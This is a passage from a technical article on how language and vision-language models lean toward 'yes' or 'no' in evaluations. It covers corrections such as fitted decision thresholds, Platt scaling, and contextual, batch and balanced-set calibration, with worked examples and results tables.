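Letting the models reason did not reliably solve the problem. It moved Sonnet 4.5's apparent lean closer to zero by 0.70 and Haiku 4.5's by 0.31. In Sonnet 4.6, the highest reasoning setting nearly eliminated the pull toward a position but not the pull toward a word. GPT-5.4-mini had an apparent lean of +0.01 without reasoning, +0.19 with low effort and +0.11 with high effort.

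A lean also affects close decisions much more than clear ones. If the log-odds drop by 1, a p of 0.50 falls to 0.27, but a p of 0.99 only falls to 0.97. Huang found the same pattern by comparing the yes/no answers with the models' numerical ratings of each action. Reversing the question changed the judgement on dilemmas where the ratings were nearly tied, but not where they clearly favoured one side. A test full of easy questions can therefore hide a lean that would matter on harder ones. Gemini 3 Flash appeared to have little lean, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it.

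The verdict itself does seem to matter in some tasks. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models judge 213 news headlines as survey respondents. On a rating scale, the models rated 39.9% of the headlines positive. When they had to choose between two letters standing for "positive" and "negative", they called only 24.6% positive, even though each letter stood for "positive" half the time.

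Lu and colleagues also report a bias toward the word "no", of −1.32 in log-odds. The models called 23.2% of headlines positive when "yes" meant positive and 59.3% when "no" did, which gives a b of −0.36. But many headlines are neutral, and for those "no" is a sensible answer to both "Is this headline positive?" and "Is this headline negative?". Some of the bias may therefore come from using questions that are not true opposites. This is less likely to explain Huang's results, because the models in that study took one side in 97.5% of their replies when they could answer the dilemmas in their own words.

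### The dispute over grammar questions

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, 74.7% of the models' answers were "yes", although only half of the sentences were grammatical. The share was 60.0% for text-davinci-002, 89.1% for text-davinci-003 and 75% for ChatGPT. For text-davinci-003, the published figures imply that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 83% of the ungrammatical ones. Its overall accuracy was only 55.6%.

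The people in that study had to press C for "correct" or N for "not correct", while the models answered an open question. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the people, the lean toward "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then did better than the human participants. Text-davinci-003 stayed close to chance, so even without the lean it could barely tell the sentences apart. The original finding was correct for the open question, but for most of the models it did not hold under the other instructions.

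### Vision-language models

Some of the strongest leans toward "yes" occur in models that answer questions about images. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on six benchmarks that pair each question with a nearly identical one that has the opposite answer. On three of them, the model answered "yes" more than 90% of the time, although "yes" was correct for about half the questions. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) found a similar lean with optical illusions. Models were nearly always right about genuine illusions, but usually said the illusion was still there after the researchers had altered the image to remove it.

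Vision-language models do not always lean this way. *To See or To Please* (2026) reports that two Qwen2.5-VL models answered "yes" only 37.0% to 38.5% of the time on POPE, where half the correct answers are "yes". On NaturalBench, which has paired questions, *VaPR* (2025) found that fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL leaned toward "yes".

The same model can appear to lean toward "yes" or "no" on the same benchmark. *CAST* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents counts in which 54% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers on POPE's popular split are "yes", and treats this as evidence of a lean toward "yes". But the accuracy and F1 it reports for the unmodified model on that split imply a "yes" rate of only about 41%. Jayakumar and Thilak measured 43% with the correct token set. Differences in decoding or prompts might explain the gap, and either could affect the "yes" rate more than any fixed property of the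 model.

The usual explanation for the lean toward "yes" is that the models were trained on image questions whose correct answer was mostly "yes". *CAST* cites earlier work for this explanation, and *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* offers a version of it as a hypothesis. It is plausible, since a model trained on few "no" answers has little opportunity to learn when to give one. But Chan and colleagues describe the references to training data in this literature as "tentative", and none of these studies tests the explanation by changing only the proportion of "yes" answers in training.

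Chan and colleagues tested a different explanation, based on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the model's next step. They suspected that LLaVA gave too much attention to system tokens, which come before the image in the prompt. In the last eight of its 32 layers, they set the attention on these tokens to zero and moved it to the image and the question. The model answered "yes" less often on all six benchmarks, and its accuracy improved on five. Removing the attention without moving it to other tokens had almost no effect. Moving it to the question worked better than moving it to the image, so too little attention to the image can't be the whole explanation.

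This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the attention and observed what happened to the answers. The experiment identifies part of the mechanism in one family of models, but not how training produced it. Both explanations could be true, since unbalanced training data could have taught the model to rely on the wrong tokens.

### Word frequency, preference training and option order

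A model may also favour whichever answer word was more common in its training text. Sonnet 4.5 leans strongly toward the word "no", which shows that a word can affect the answer apart from its meaning, but not that its frequency is the reason. If frequency were the main cause, models trained on similar text should mostly lean the same way, but the Qwen3 models did not.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison by Cheung and colleagues of three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot leaned toward "no", but the pretrained version and a version tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. The pretrained version had already learned from the bulk of the text, so this result also counts against word frequency as the cause of the lean. It is good evidence that chat tuning introduced the lean in this model, at least for moral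 dilemmas, but it does not identify which part of the tuning was responsible.

Preference training can change a model's lean toward "yes" or "no", and the direction seems to depend on the training examples. It may push a model toward "yes" because it rewards replies that people rate highly, and people may prefer a model that agrees with them. The grammar study fits this explanation. OpenAI made text-davinci-003 by adding preference training to text-davinci-002, and the share of "yes" answers rose from 60.0% to 89.1%. But agreeableness cannot explain why Llama's chat tuning produced a lean toward "no", or why Sonnet 4.5 tended to say "no" to both "approve" and "oppose". In the *VaPR* experiments, preference training moved vision-language models from favouring "yes" to favouring "no".

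The evidence for option order is the most direct, because Huang changed only the order of the options. The effect was substantial in Haiku 4.5, at −0.33. In the yes/no questions, the Gemini models favoured the first option, while every Claude model with a sizeable effect favoured the last. Order can therefore contribute to a lean toward either "yes" or "no", but it was usually not the largest part of that lean.

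### Which leans one threshold can remove

An evaluator who uses the same prompt format for every item can correct a lean without knowing its cause. The effects of the word, its position and the verdict all shift the same log-odds. If together they add 1 to the log-odds of every item, raising the threshold by 1 cancels them.

One threshold cannot correct two different leans in the same test. Suppose half the questions use a wording for which the invented model's log-odds centre on 3 for yes-items and 1 for no-items. The other half use a wording that lowers all the log-odds by 4, to centre on −1 and −3. With a separate threshold for each wording, at 2 and −2, 84% of the labels are correct. The best single threshold gets only 67% right, because it suits one wording and gives nearly all the questions in the other the same label. The AUROC for the whole test also drops to 0.73, although it is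 still 0.92 within each wording.

This can happen when a test mixes wordings, tasks or languages. In Braun's plain yes/no questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to 95% of the German items and 41% of the English ones. The tasks also differed, so differences in the correct answers may explain some of the gap, but an evaluator should check such groups separately before using one threshold for all of them.

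Other errors raise the scores of only some items. A model may give an altered illusion a high yes-score because it resembles a famous one, while its scores for other no-items stay low. A threshold high enough to reject the altered image may also reject genuine illusions. When asked "Is it not correct that...?", Opus 4.7 said "yes" more often to no-items than to yes-items. If its yes-scores follow the same pattern, moving the threshold will not correct their order.

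Asking both a question and its reverse about each item can correct some leans that a single threshold cannot. The lean can vary between items, as long as it is the same for both versions of the question, because the calculation uses two scores for the same item. The method needs no labelled data, but it takes two forward passes per item and works only if the two questions are true opposites.

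## Fitting a decision threshold on labelled held-out data

When a model ranks questions well but its yes-scores are all too high or too low, an evaluator can recover much of the lost accuracy by moving the threshold. This requires some labelled items but no retraining. Standard software uses a threshold of 0.5 by default. According to *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the guide to the machine-learning library scikit-learn, that value is a hard-coded rule and a poor choice for most uses. In the guide's insurance example, the best threshold was around 0.02.

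### The procedure

1. Split the labelled items at random into a calibration set and a test set.
2. Run the readout on each calibration item and record its log-odds s.
3. Sort the items by s.
4. List the candidate cuts, which are the midpoints between neighbouring scores, plus one value below the lowest score and one above the highest.
5. For each candidate, label every item above it "yes" and the rest "no", and calculate the objective, such as accuracy.
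6. Keep the candidate with the best result and freeze it.
7. Run the readout on the test set, apply the frozen cut and report the result. Do this once.

No other candidates are needed, because moving the cut between two neighbouring scores doesn't change any label.

This example uses ten invented calibration items. The five yes-items have log-odds of 1.6, 2.3, 2.9, 3.4 and 4.1, and the five no-items have −0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.6. The last column of the table gives the total loss if a wrong "yes" counts as 4 and a wrong "no" counts as 1.

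| Cut (s) | Yes-items labelled "yes" | No-items labelled "no" | Correct labels | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.67 | 20 |
| 0.15 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.77 | 12 |
| 1.15 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0.83 | 8 |
| 1.50 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 0.91 | 4 |
| 1.95 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 2.45 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.67 | 6 |
| 2.75 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 3.15 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0.57 | 3 |
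| 3.75 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.33 | 4 |
| Above 4.1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.00 | 5 |

The usual cut, s = 0, gives the same labels as 0.15 and labels six items correctly. A cut of 1.50 labels nine correctly and also has the highest F1. With the unequal error weights, the best cut is 2.75, which misses two yes-items but avoids the more heavily weighted false yes.

Sometimes two separate thresholds do equally well. Sheng and Ling (*Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, 2006) choose the one with the wider range of good values around it, because a small change in the scores is then less likely to matter.

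They also use cross-validation, which means training the classifier on part of the data, scoring the rest, and rotating the parts until every item has a score. Without it, the classifier would be scoring items it had trained on, and those scores would be unrealistically good. A chat model doesn't need this step if the calibration items are new to it and don't appear as examples in the prompt. Similarly, scikit-learn allows fitting a threshold directly when the classifier is already trained and the labelled items are new.

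Some evaluators instead try evenly spaced values of p, such as 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. This can miss the best threshold when a model is very confident, because all log-odds above 4.6 correspond to values of p between 0.99 and 1. Using midpoints between the sorted log-odds as candidate thresholds avoids this problem.

### The running example

The invented model has log-odds centred on 3 for yes-items and 1 for no-items, and half of the questions are yes-items. On a large calibration set, the procedure would find a cut close to s = 2, or p = 0.88. For 200 questions, the labels change as follows:

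| | Cut at s = 0 | Cut at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-items labelled "yes" | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| No-items labelled "no" | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy | 57.9% | 84.1% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The best threshold is s = 2, where the two bell curves cross. Just below that point, no-items are more common than yes-items, so raising the threshold to 2 corrects more errors than it introduces. Raising it further introduces more errors than it corrects, because yes-items are more common above 2.

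Accuracy rises by 26 points, but the model now misses about 16 of the 100 yes-items, up from almost none. The AUROC stays the same because changing the threshold doesn't change how the model ranks items.

Fitting the threshold on the ten-item calibration set gave 1.50 instead of 2. On new questions from the same two distributions, that threshold would be right 81% of the time, compared with 90% on the items used to choose it.

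### How the objective determines the cut

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so the best threshold depends on the share of items labelled "yes". If that share is small, a model that seldom answers "yes" scores well.

**Balanced accuracy** gives yes-items and no-items equal total weight. With 16 yes-items and 84 no-items, one missed yes-item counts as much as 5.25 wrongly labelled no-items. Some studies maximise Youden's index instead, which is the true-positive rate plus the true-negative rate minus 1. This equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so maximising either gives the same threshold. Balanced accuracy is scikit-learn's default objective for threshold tuning.

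**F1** ignores correct "no" labels, which gives its best cut some unusual properties. Let P be the number of yes-items, L the number of items labelled "yes", and TP the number of correct "yes" labels. Then

F1 = 2 × TP / (P + L).

Suppose the evaluator labels one more item "yes", and the item has probability q of being a yes-item. On average, this adds 2q to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises if 2q is greater than the current F1, or equivalently if q is greater than half of it. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that the best threshold on a calibrated probability is exactly half the best attainable F1. If probabilities are calibrated, then 80% of the items with a probability of 0.8, for example, really are yes-items.

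Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this cut is never above 0.5. It also depends on the other items in the test. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with probability 0.1 gets the label "yes" if it has the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where every other item has probability 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the cut is 1/3 and the same item gets the label "no".

If a model is useless and gives every item the same score, labelling everything "yes" maximises the expected F1, even if yes-items are very rare. Lipton and colleagues studied this problem with 26,853 subject labels for medical articles. When a classifier had lost the information it needed to recognise a rare label, the F1-optimal threshold led it to assign that label far too often. An evaluator who fits a threshold for F1 should therefore also check the share of items labelled "yes".

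**Unequal costs** apply when one mistake is worse than the other. The scikit-learn guide gives the example of tumour detection, where missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test. Let c_FP be the cost of a wrong "yes" and c_FN the cost of a wrong "no", with no cost for correct labels. For an item whose probability of being a yes-item is q, labelling it "yes" has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c_FP, and labelling it "no" has an expected cost of q × c_FN. These are equal when q is

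t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

This is the simplest case of a rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). The general rule also allows penalties for correct labels. If the two mistakes are equally bad, t is 0.5. If a wrong "yes" is four times as bad as a wrong "no", t is 0.8.

### Why the formulas fail on raw yes-scores

Both formulas require calibrated probabilities, and a lean makes the yes-scores uncalibrated. For the invented model on a balanced test, the log-odds that an item with score s is a yes-item are 2s − 4. This is the logarithm of the yes-curve's height at s divided by the no-curve's height at s.

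| Log-odds (s) | Yes-score (p) | True probability of a yes-item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Suppose a wrong "yes" has a penalty of 4 and a wrong "no" has a penalty of 1, so that t is 0.8. Applying this threshold directly to the yes-score puts the cut at s = 1.39, which gives a total penalty of about 145 on 200 balanced questions. The true probability reaches 0.8 at s = 2.69, and a cut there reduces the total to about 56. Even the cut with the best accuracy, s = 2, does better than s = 1.39, with a total of about 79.

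The F1 rule works in the same way. The highest F1 the invented model can reach is 0.844, so the cut should be where the true probability is half that, 0.42. This point is at s = 1.84, where the yes-score is 0.86.

When scores rank items well but are uncalibrated, Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment. Elkan's example is naive Bayes, a simple classifier whose probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1, as first-token probabilities often are. Sheng and Ling tested the same idea with decision trees on 12 datasets. The fitted threshold led to clearly lower costs than the formula on nine datasets and identical costs on one. Decision trees are very different from chat models, but the reason for fitting the threshold is the same.

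### Platt scaling

The evaluator can also use the calibration set to turn the yes-scores into better probabilities. Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, replaces the score s with

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b)).

The software sets a and b to make the correct answers in the calibration set as probable as possible. Changing b shifts all the scores by the same amount, which can cancel a constant bias toward yes or no. Changing a compresses or stretches the scores, which corrects general overconfidence or underconfidence.

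For the invented model, a large balanced calibration set would give values close to a = 2 and b = −4, which reproduce the true probabilities in the table. Labelling items "yes" when p′ is above 0.5 is the same as using a cut at s = −b/a, which is again 2, so the two methods give the same labels here.

Direct search and Platt scaling can give different thresholds on real data. Direct search maximises the evaluator's chosen measure and requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions. Platt scaling fits one curve to all the items, including those far from the cut. If the true relationship has a different shape, as it does when one bell curve is wider than the other, a good fit far from the cut can put the 0.5 point in the wrong place.

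Platt scaling gives the evaluator a probability for each item, so if the costs change, the new threshold follows from the cost rule without another search. An evaluator who only needs labels for one fixed objective has little reason to use it, but it is a better choice when other people will use the scores for different purposes.

Platt scaling doesn't improve the ranking either. As long as a is positive, a higher s gives a higher p′, so the AUROC stays the same. If a is negative, the model has ranked the calibration items backwards, as some models did in Laubrock's test with German texts. Platt scaling would then reverse the order, but the evaluator should first find out whether the model has misunderstood the question.

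How the score ranks items limits how well any threshold can perform. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that, for F1 and similar measures, a single threshold can reach the best possible result if the score ranks items in the same order as their true probabilities. A constant lean toward yes or no doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't lower the best attainable F1.

### Results on separate test data

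*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) fits thresholds on one set of items and tests them on another. Jev is a commercial decision model from TypeSafe AI. It returns probabilities instead of text. The paper compares it with two chat models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, whose judgements are read from their first-token probabilities. Both chat models had a median answer mass of at least 0.997.

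For four datasets, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 on 1,000 training or validation examples and applied it unchanged to the test data. They fitted a separate threshold for each model and question. UNFAIR-ToS asks about eight kinds of unfair clause in terms of service, and GoEmotions asks about 28 emotions in short comments. ToxicChat contains messages to chatbots, and AGB-DE asks whether clauses in German consumer contracts are void. The table shows F1 at 0.5 and at the fitted threshold. F1 is pooled over all labels for UNFAIR-ToS and averaged over the emotions for GoEmotions.

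| Task | Jev, 0.5 | Jev, fitted | Qwen, 0.5 | Qwen, fitted | Gemma, 0.5 | Gemma, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNFAIR-ToS | 0.499 | 0.748 | 0.582 | 0.757 | 0.302 | 0.510 |
| GoEmotions | 0.243 | 0.353 | 0.255 | 0.323 | 0.211 | 0.267 |
| ToxicChat, jailbreaks | 0.717 | 0.833 | 0.743 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.680 |
| ToxicChat, toxicity | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.703 | 0.735 |
| AGB-DE | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.066 | 0.142 |

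The fitted threshold improved the result in 13 of 15 cases, made no difference in one and slightly lowered it in one. The largest gains came from the questions with many rare labels. On tasks of this kind, Jev's average probability of "yes" was 0.209, although "yes" was correct only 4.1% of the time. Its fitted thresholds for GoEmotions had a median of 0.86, which is further evidence that the scores were too high, because the best threshold for F1 cannot be above 0.5 when probabilities are calibrated.

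Jev leaned slightly towards "no" on tasks with a single yes/no question, giving "yes" an average probability of 0.465 when 51.8% of the correct answers were "yes". In a set of 116 messages, some of which tried to hijack a model with hidden instructions, every message Jev flagged was a real attack, but it missed half of the attacks. Its AUROC was 0.982, so a lower threshold would probably have caught many more. Using one threshold for all of Jev's tasks would therefore be a mistake.

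On AGB-DE, fitting a threshold couldn't correct for the overlap between the scores of void and valid clauses. For Jev, 0.5 was already the best threshold on the 1,000 fitting examples. Jev's AUROC was 0.784 and only 4.9% of the clauses were void, so any threshold that caught many void clauses also flagged many valid ones. Qwen labelled no clause void at 0.5, which gave it an F1 of 0. A fitted threshold raised this to 0.179, which is still poor.

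Fitting the threshold can also help classifiers trained for a specific task. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) raised the average F1 for one pair of value categories from 0.41 to 0.57 this way.

### Matching social media posts to fact-checks

A threshold fitted to one measure can give worse results on another measure than a threshold of 0.5 would. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked seven chat models whether an existing fact-check was relevant to a social media post. The dataset had 16,000 pairs in 20 languages, and human annotators had marked 16% of them as relevant.

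The main measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". An additional experiment used the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to fit a threshold for each combination of model and prompt. It covered three prompts: one with only the question, one with a description of the task, and one with the description and ten worked examples. It excluded prompts that asked for reasoning, because the answer could then appear anywhere in the reply.

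These are the results with the task description. The first three columns of figures come from the models' ordinary answers.

| Model | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Macro F1 | Fitted cut (p) | Macro F1 at fitted cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 123B | 0.96 | 0.77 | 73.33 | 1.00 | 84 |
| Command R+ 104B | 0.79 | 0.91 | 82.02 | 0.22 | 79 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.98 | 0.64 | 64.05 | 1.00 | 78 |
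| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.95 | 0.73 | 70.43 | 0.87 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.77 | 70.81 | 0.61 | 73 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.73 | 0.90 | 77.99 | 0.00 | 73 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 63.96 | 0.84 | 64 |

Qwen 2.5 72B gained about 14 points of macro F1. It had accepted nearly all the relevant pairs but also 36% of the irrelevant ones, and a much higher threshold corrected this. Command R+ lost about 3 points and Qwen 2.5 7B about 5. Across all three prompts, macro F1 rose in 10 of the 21 model-prompt combinations, fell in 9 and stayed the same in 2.

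Macro F1 could fall because Vykopal and colleagues chose the cuts with the highest Youden's index, not the highest macro F1. There were more than five irrelevant pairs for every relevant one, so a small drop in the true-negative rate produced many wrong "yes" labels. The study does not give the rates at the fitted cuts, but suppose the lower cut raised Command R+'s true-positive rate from 0.79 to 0.88 and lowered its true-negative rate from 0.91 to 0.86. Balanced accuracy would rise from 0.85 to 0.87, but macro F1 would fall from 0.82 to 0.79, which is the size of the drop they reported.

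Vykopal and colleagues describe no separate calibration set, so they seem to have fitted each cut on the same pairs they used to score it. This would inflate the gains, but only slightly, because fitting a single number to 16,000 pairs should cause little overfitting. If they had chosen the cut with the best macro F1 on those pairs, it could not have done worse than a cut of 0.5, because 0.5 would have been one of the options. The drops in macro F1 therefore come from the choice of objective, unless the written answers differed from the labels produced by a cut of 0.5.

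If fact-checkers would rather look through some irrelevant results than repeat work already done, the fitted thresholds may still be more useful to them, and macro F1 is the wrong measure to report.

Nine of the 21 thresholds were at most 0.10 or at least 0.90, because the models gave most pairs a probability close to 0 or 1. A threshold printed as 1.00 could be any log-odds value above about 5.3, so another evaluator could not reproduce the labels from the rounded figure.

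Setting a threshold by eye can cause similar problems. In *RETUYT-INCO at BEA 2025 Shared Task*, Góngora, Sastre and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to judge tutors' replies as "Yes", "No" or "To some extent". The model rarely chose the third label, so they looked at its average probabilities and wrote threshold rules by hand. Macro F1 rose on two of the four tasks and fell on the other two, while accuracy fell on all four by 6 to 10 points. They had also retrained the model on less data to hold out some items for setting the thresholds, which may explain part of the loss.

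### Low cuts for decision models

The best threshold can also be far below 0.5. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three decision models (Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions), so the results may not apply to general chat models.

The test used three datasets in which several options can be correct. The models had to identify the software tools a request needs (MetaTool), the passages that support an answer (HotpotQA), and the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that a state had violated (ECtHR). Munot asked a separate yes/no question about each option and looked for the threshold that most often selected all the correct options and no others.

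| Model | MetaTool | HotpotQA | ECtHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Liquid d1 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The best threshold was below 0.5 for six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and for eight when Munot maximised F1 instead. Both searches used the evaluation data, so they do not show how well a threshold would work on new items.

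Even the best thresholds selected exactly the right set of options in only 24% to 54% of the examples. This was partly because the models scored every correct option above every wrong one in only 42% to 76% of the examples. Even in those examples, the best single threshold selected the right set only 49% to 71% of the time, because a threshold that separated the options in one example was too high or too low for another.

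The wording of the question may explain some of the low cuts. One HotpotQA example asks whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, and the answer requires two passages, each with one player's date of birth. When Munot asked whether each passage "supports the answer", Jev gave the two correct passages 0.31 and 0.14 and no other passage more than 0.05. A cut of 0.10 would select the right two, while 0.5 would select neither. When the prompt asked instead whether the passage had information that answers part of the question, the scores rose to 0.63 and 0.52, the highest wrong passage scored 0.10, and the usual cut of 0.5 worked. Neither passage supports the answer on its own, so the low scores may reflect a reasonable reading of "supports the answer" instead of a lean toward "no".

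## Correcting the lean with few or no labels

An evaluator with few or no labelled items can still estimate how far a model leans. One way is to ask every question in reverse. Other methods, which need less compute, estimate the lean as a single number and subtract it from every score.

These methods divide the probability of "yes" by a weight u and the probability of "no" by a weight v, then choose the larger result. This changes the log-odds s to s − ln(u/v). If c = ln(u/v), an item is labelled "yes" when s is greater than c, so subtracting the lean is the same as moving the threshold from 0 to c. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) puts several published corrections in this form, and the corrections differ only in how they choose c.

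| Method | The constant c | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Log-odds of "yes" for an empty question | Nothing beyond the prompt |
| Batch calibration | Mean log-odds of the test items | Unlabelled test items |
| RBCorr | Mean log-odds of a set with equally many yes-items and no-items | A small labelled set |
| Prevalence matching | The value that the right share of test items exceeds | Unlabelled test items and the prevalence |

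Because they only move the threshold, none of these methods can beat the best threshold that labels would have found on the same items.

### Asking an empty question

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, introduced contextual calibration. The evaluator keeps the prompt but replaces the question with text that has no content, such as "N/A". A model without a lean should then give both answers a probability of 0.5. If its yes-score for the empty question is p₀ instead, the method divides p by p₀ and 1 − p by 1 − p₀, so that

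c = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)).

In one example, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 0.618 when the prompt contained two labelled film reviews followed by "N/A". c is therefore 0.48, and a real review counts as positive only if "Positive" gets a probability above 0.618. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string in their experiments.

With four labelled examples in the prompt, the correction raised the accuracy of a small GPT-3 model on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model rose only from 93.6% to 94.3%. The gain also depended on the choice of empty text. In a test where the uncorrected accuracy was 66.5%, "the" gave 69.1% and "the man." gave 79.4%. Without labels, an evaluator can't tell which of these texts works best.

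Some empty questions are not neutral. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of QNLI, a task that pairs a question with a sentence that may answer it. If both the question and the sentence are replaced with "N/A", the model may treat them as a match and lean toward "entailment". Contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on this task from 81.2% to 56.9%. It could fail in the same way on a yes/no question that compares two texts.

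The constant can also have the right sign but be too small. Guo and Yuan tested five models with 20 pairs of answer words, including "yes" and "no". In 45 of the 86 settings, the model gave the same answer to at least 80% of the questions and its accuracy was close to chance. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of the 45. In the 38 most extreme settings, the log-odds for the empty question always had the same sign as the average for real questions, but were often much closer to zero. The correction failed whenever they were below 55% of that average.

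### Averaging over the test items

Batch calibration, which Zhou and colleagues proposed, uses the real questions instead of an empty one. For M test items with log-odds s₁ to s_M,

c = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) / M.

An item gets the label "yes" if its score is above the average, c. On a balanced test, the invented model's log-odds centre on 3 for half the items and on 1 for the other half, so c is 2. A large labelled calibration set would give the same threshold.

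Zhou and colleagues found that about 10 unlabelled items were enough for good results. The invented model behaves similarly. The mean of ten random questions has a standard error of about 0.45, and a cut that far from 2 gives 81.8% accuracy, compared with 84.1% at the best cut. If the items arrive over time, the evaluator can keep a running average.

Across 13 tasks with one labelled example per class in the prompt, average accuracy changed as follows:

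| Model | No correction | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 66.2% | 62.4% | 74.4% |
| PaLM 2-L | 75.2% | 77.8% | 81.1% |

Batch calibration did not always help, and it lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy by about 3 points on each of two tasks that ask whether two sentences mean the same thing. Zhou and colleagues also describe a version that multiplies the batch mean by a number chosen using labelled data. With two possible answers, this amounts to fitting a threshold, because changing the multiplier can put the threshold anywhere unless the batch mean is 0. In a separate comparison, this version raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy by only one point.

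In Guo and Yuan's test, batch calibration restored the normal balance of answers in all 45 settings, but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the scores contained almost no information about the question, so splitting them at the average produced a mix of yes and no answers whose accuracy was still close to chance. A yes-rate near 50% therefore doesn't show that the correction worked.

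Batch calibration doesn't guarantee a balanced yes-rate either. *TriCalRAG* (2026) tested two models with three kinds of prompt on four datasets of computer logs. Half the logs contained a fault. Before any correction, the models labelled fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the logs faulty in 11 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. This happened in 10 combinations with contextual calibration and 12 with batch calibration.

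One possible cause is that a few extreme scores can pull the mean away from the middle. If 90 items have log-odds of 1 and ten have log-odds of −20, the mean is −1.1, and a threshold set there still labels 90% of the items "yes". First-token scores are often this extreme. Using the median instead would avoid the problem.

### Averaging over a balanced set

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, average over a small calibration set that contains equal numbers of yes-items and no-items. For two answers,

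c = ½ × (mean s of the yes-items + mean s of the no-items).

The method needs labels only to balance the set, not to measure how many items a threshold gets right. For the invented model, c is 2 whatever the mix of questions in the test. This midpoint gives the best balanced accuracy when both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, and nearly the best when the widths differ moderately. If the yes-items' scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, the midpoint's balanced accuracy would be less than 0.1 points below that of the best threshold.

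Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 open-weight models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama3.1 families. Each family supplied two sizes, and each size came in a base version and an instruction-tuned version. Four datasets contained yes/no questions:

- ARITH has sums, such as whether 2 plus 4 equals 6.
- bAbI tests reading comprehension with very short passages.
- COMPS asks about properties, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun.
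- EWoK asks about everyday situations, such as whether someone who makes another person's job easier is helping.

The other six datasets had three or four possible answers, and on these the method subtracts a separate constant for each answer. They were SNLI and MultiNLI, where the task is to identify how two sentences are logically related, and four subject areas of MMLU.

Bhatt and Ivanova tested how large the calibration set has to be by drawing 100 random sets each of 20, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 items. Accuracy improved only slightly with size, and about 100 items gave stable results. The invented model shows why so few are enough. With 20 items, the standard error of c is about 0.22, and a cut that far from 2 still gives 83.5% accuracy on a balanced test.

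The comparison of the three methods used Llama-3.1-8B and a prompt with two worked examples. The table shows the results for yes/no questions. The last two columns show how many percentage points the yes-rate was from 50% before and after RBCorr.

| Dataset | Version | Accuracy before | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARITH | Base | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 | 20.3 | 0.9 |
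| ARITH | Instruct | 78.8% | +3.2 | +5.2 | +5.8 | 15.9 | 0.8 |
| bAbI | Base | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 | 41.0 | 0.9 |
| bAbI | Instruct | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 | 13.1 | 1.1 |
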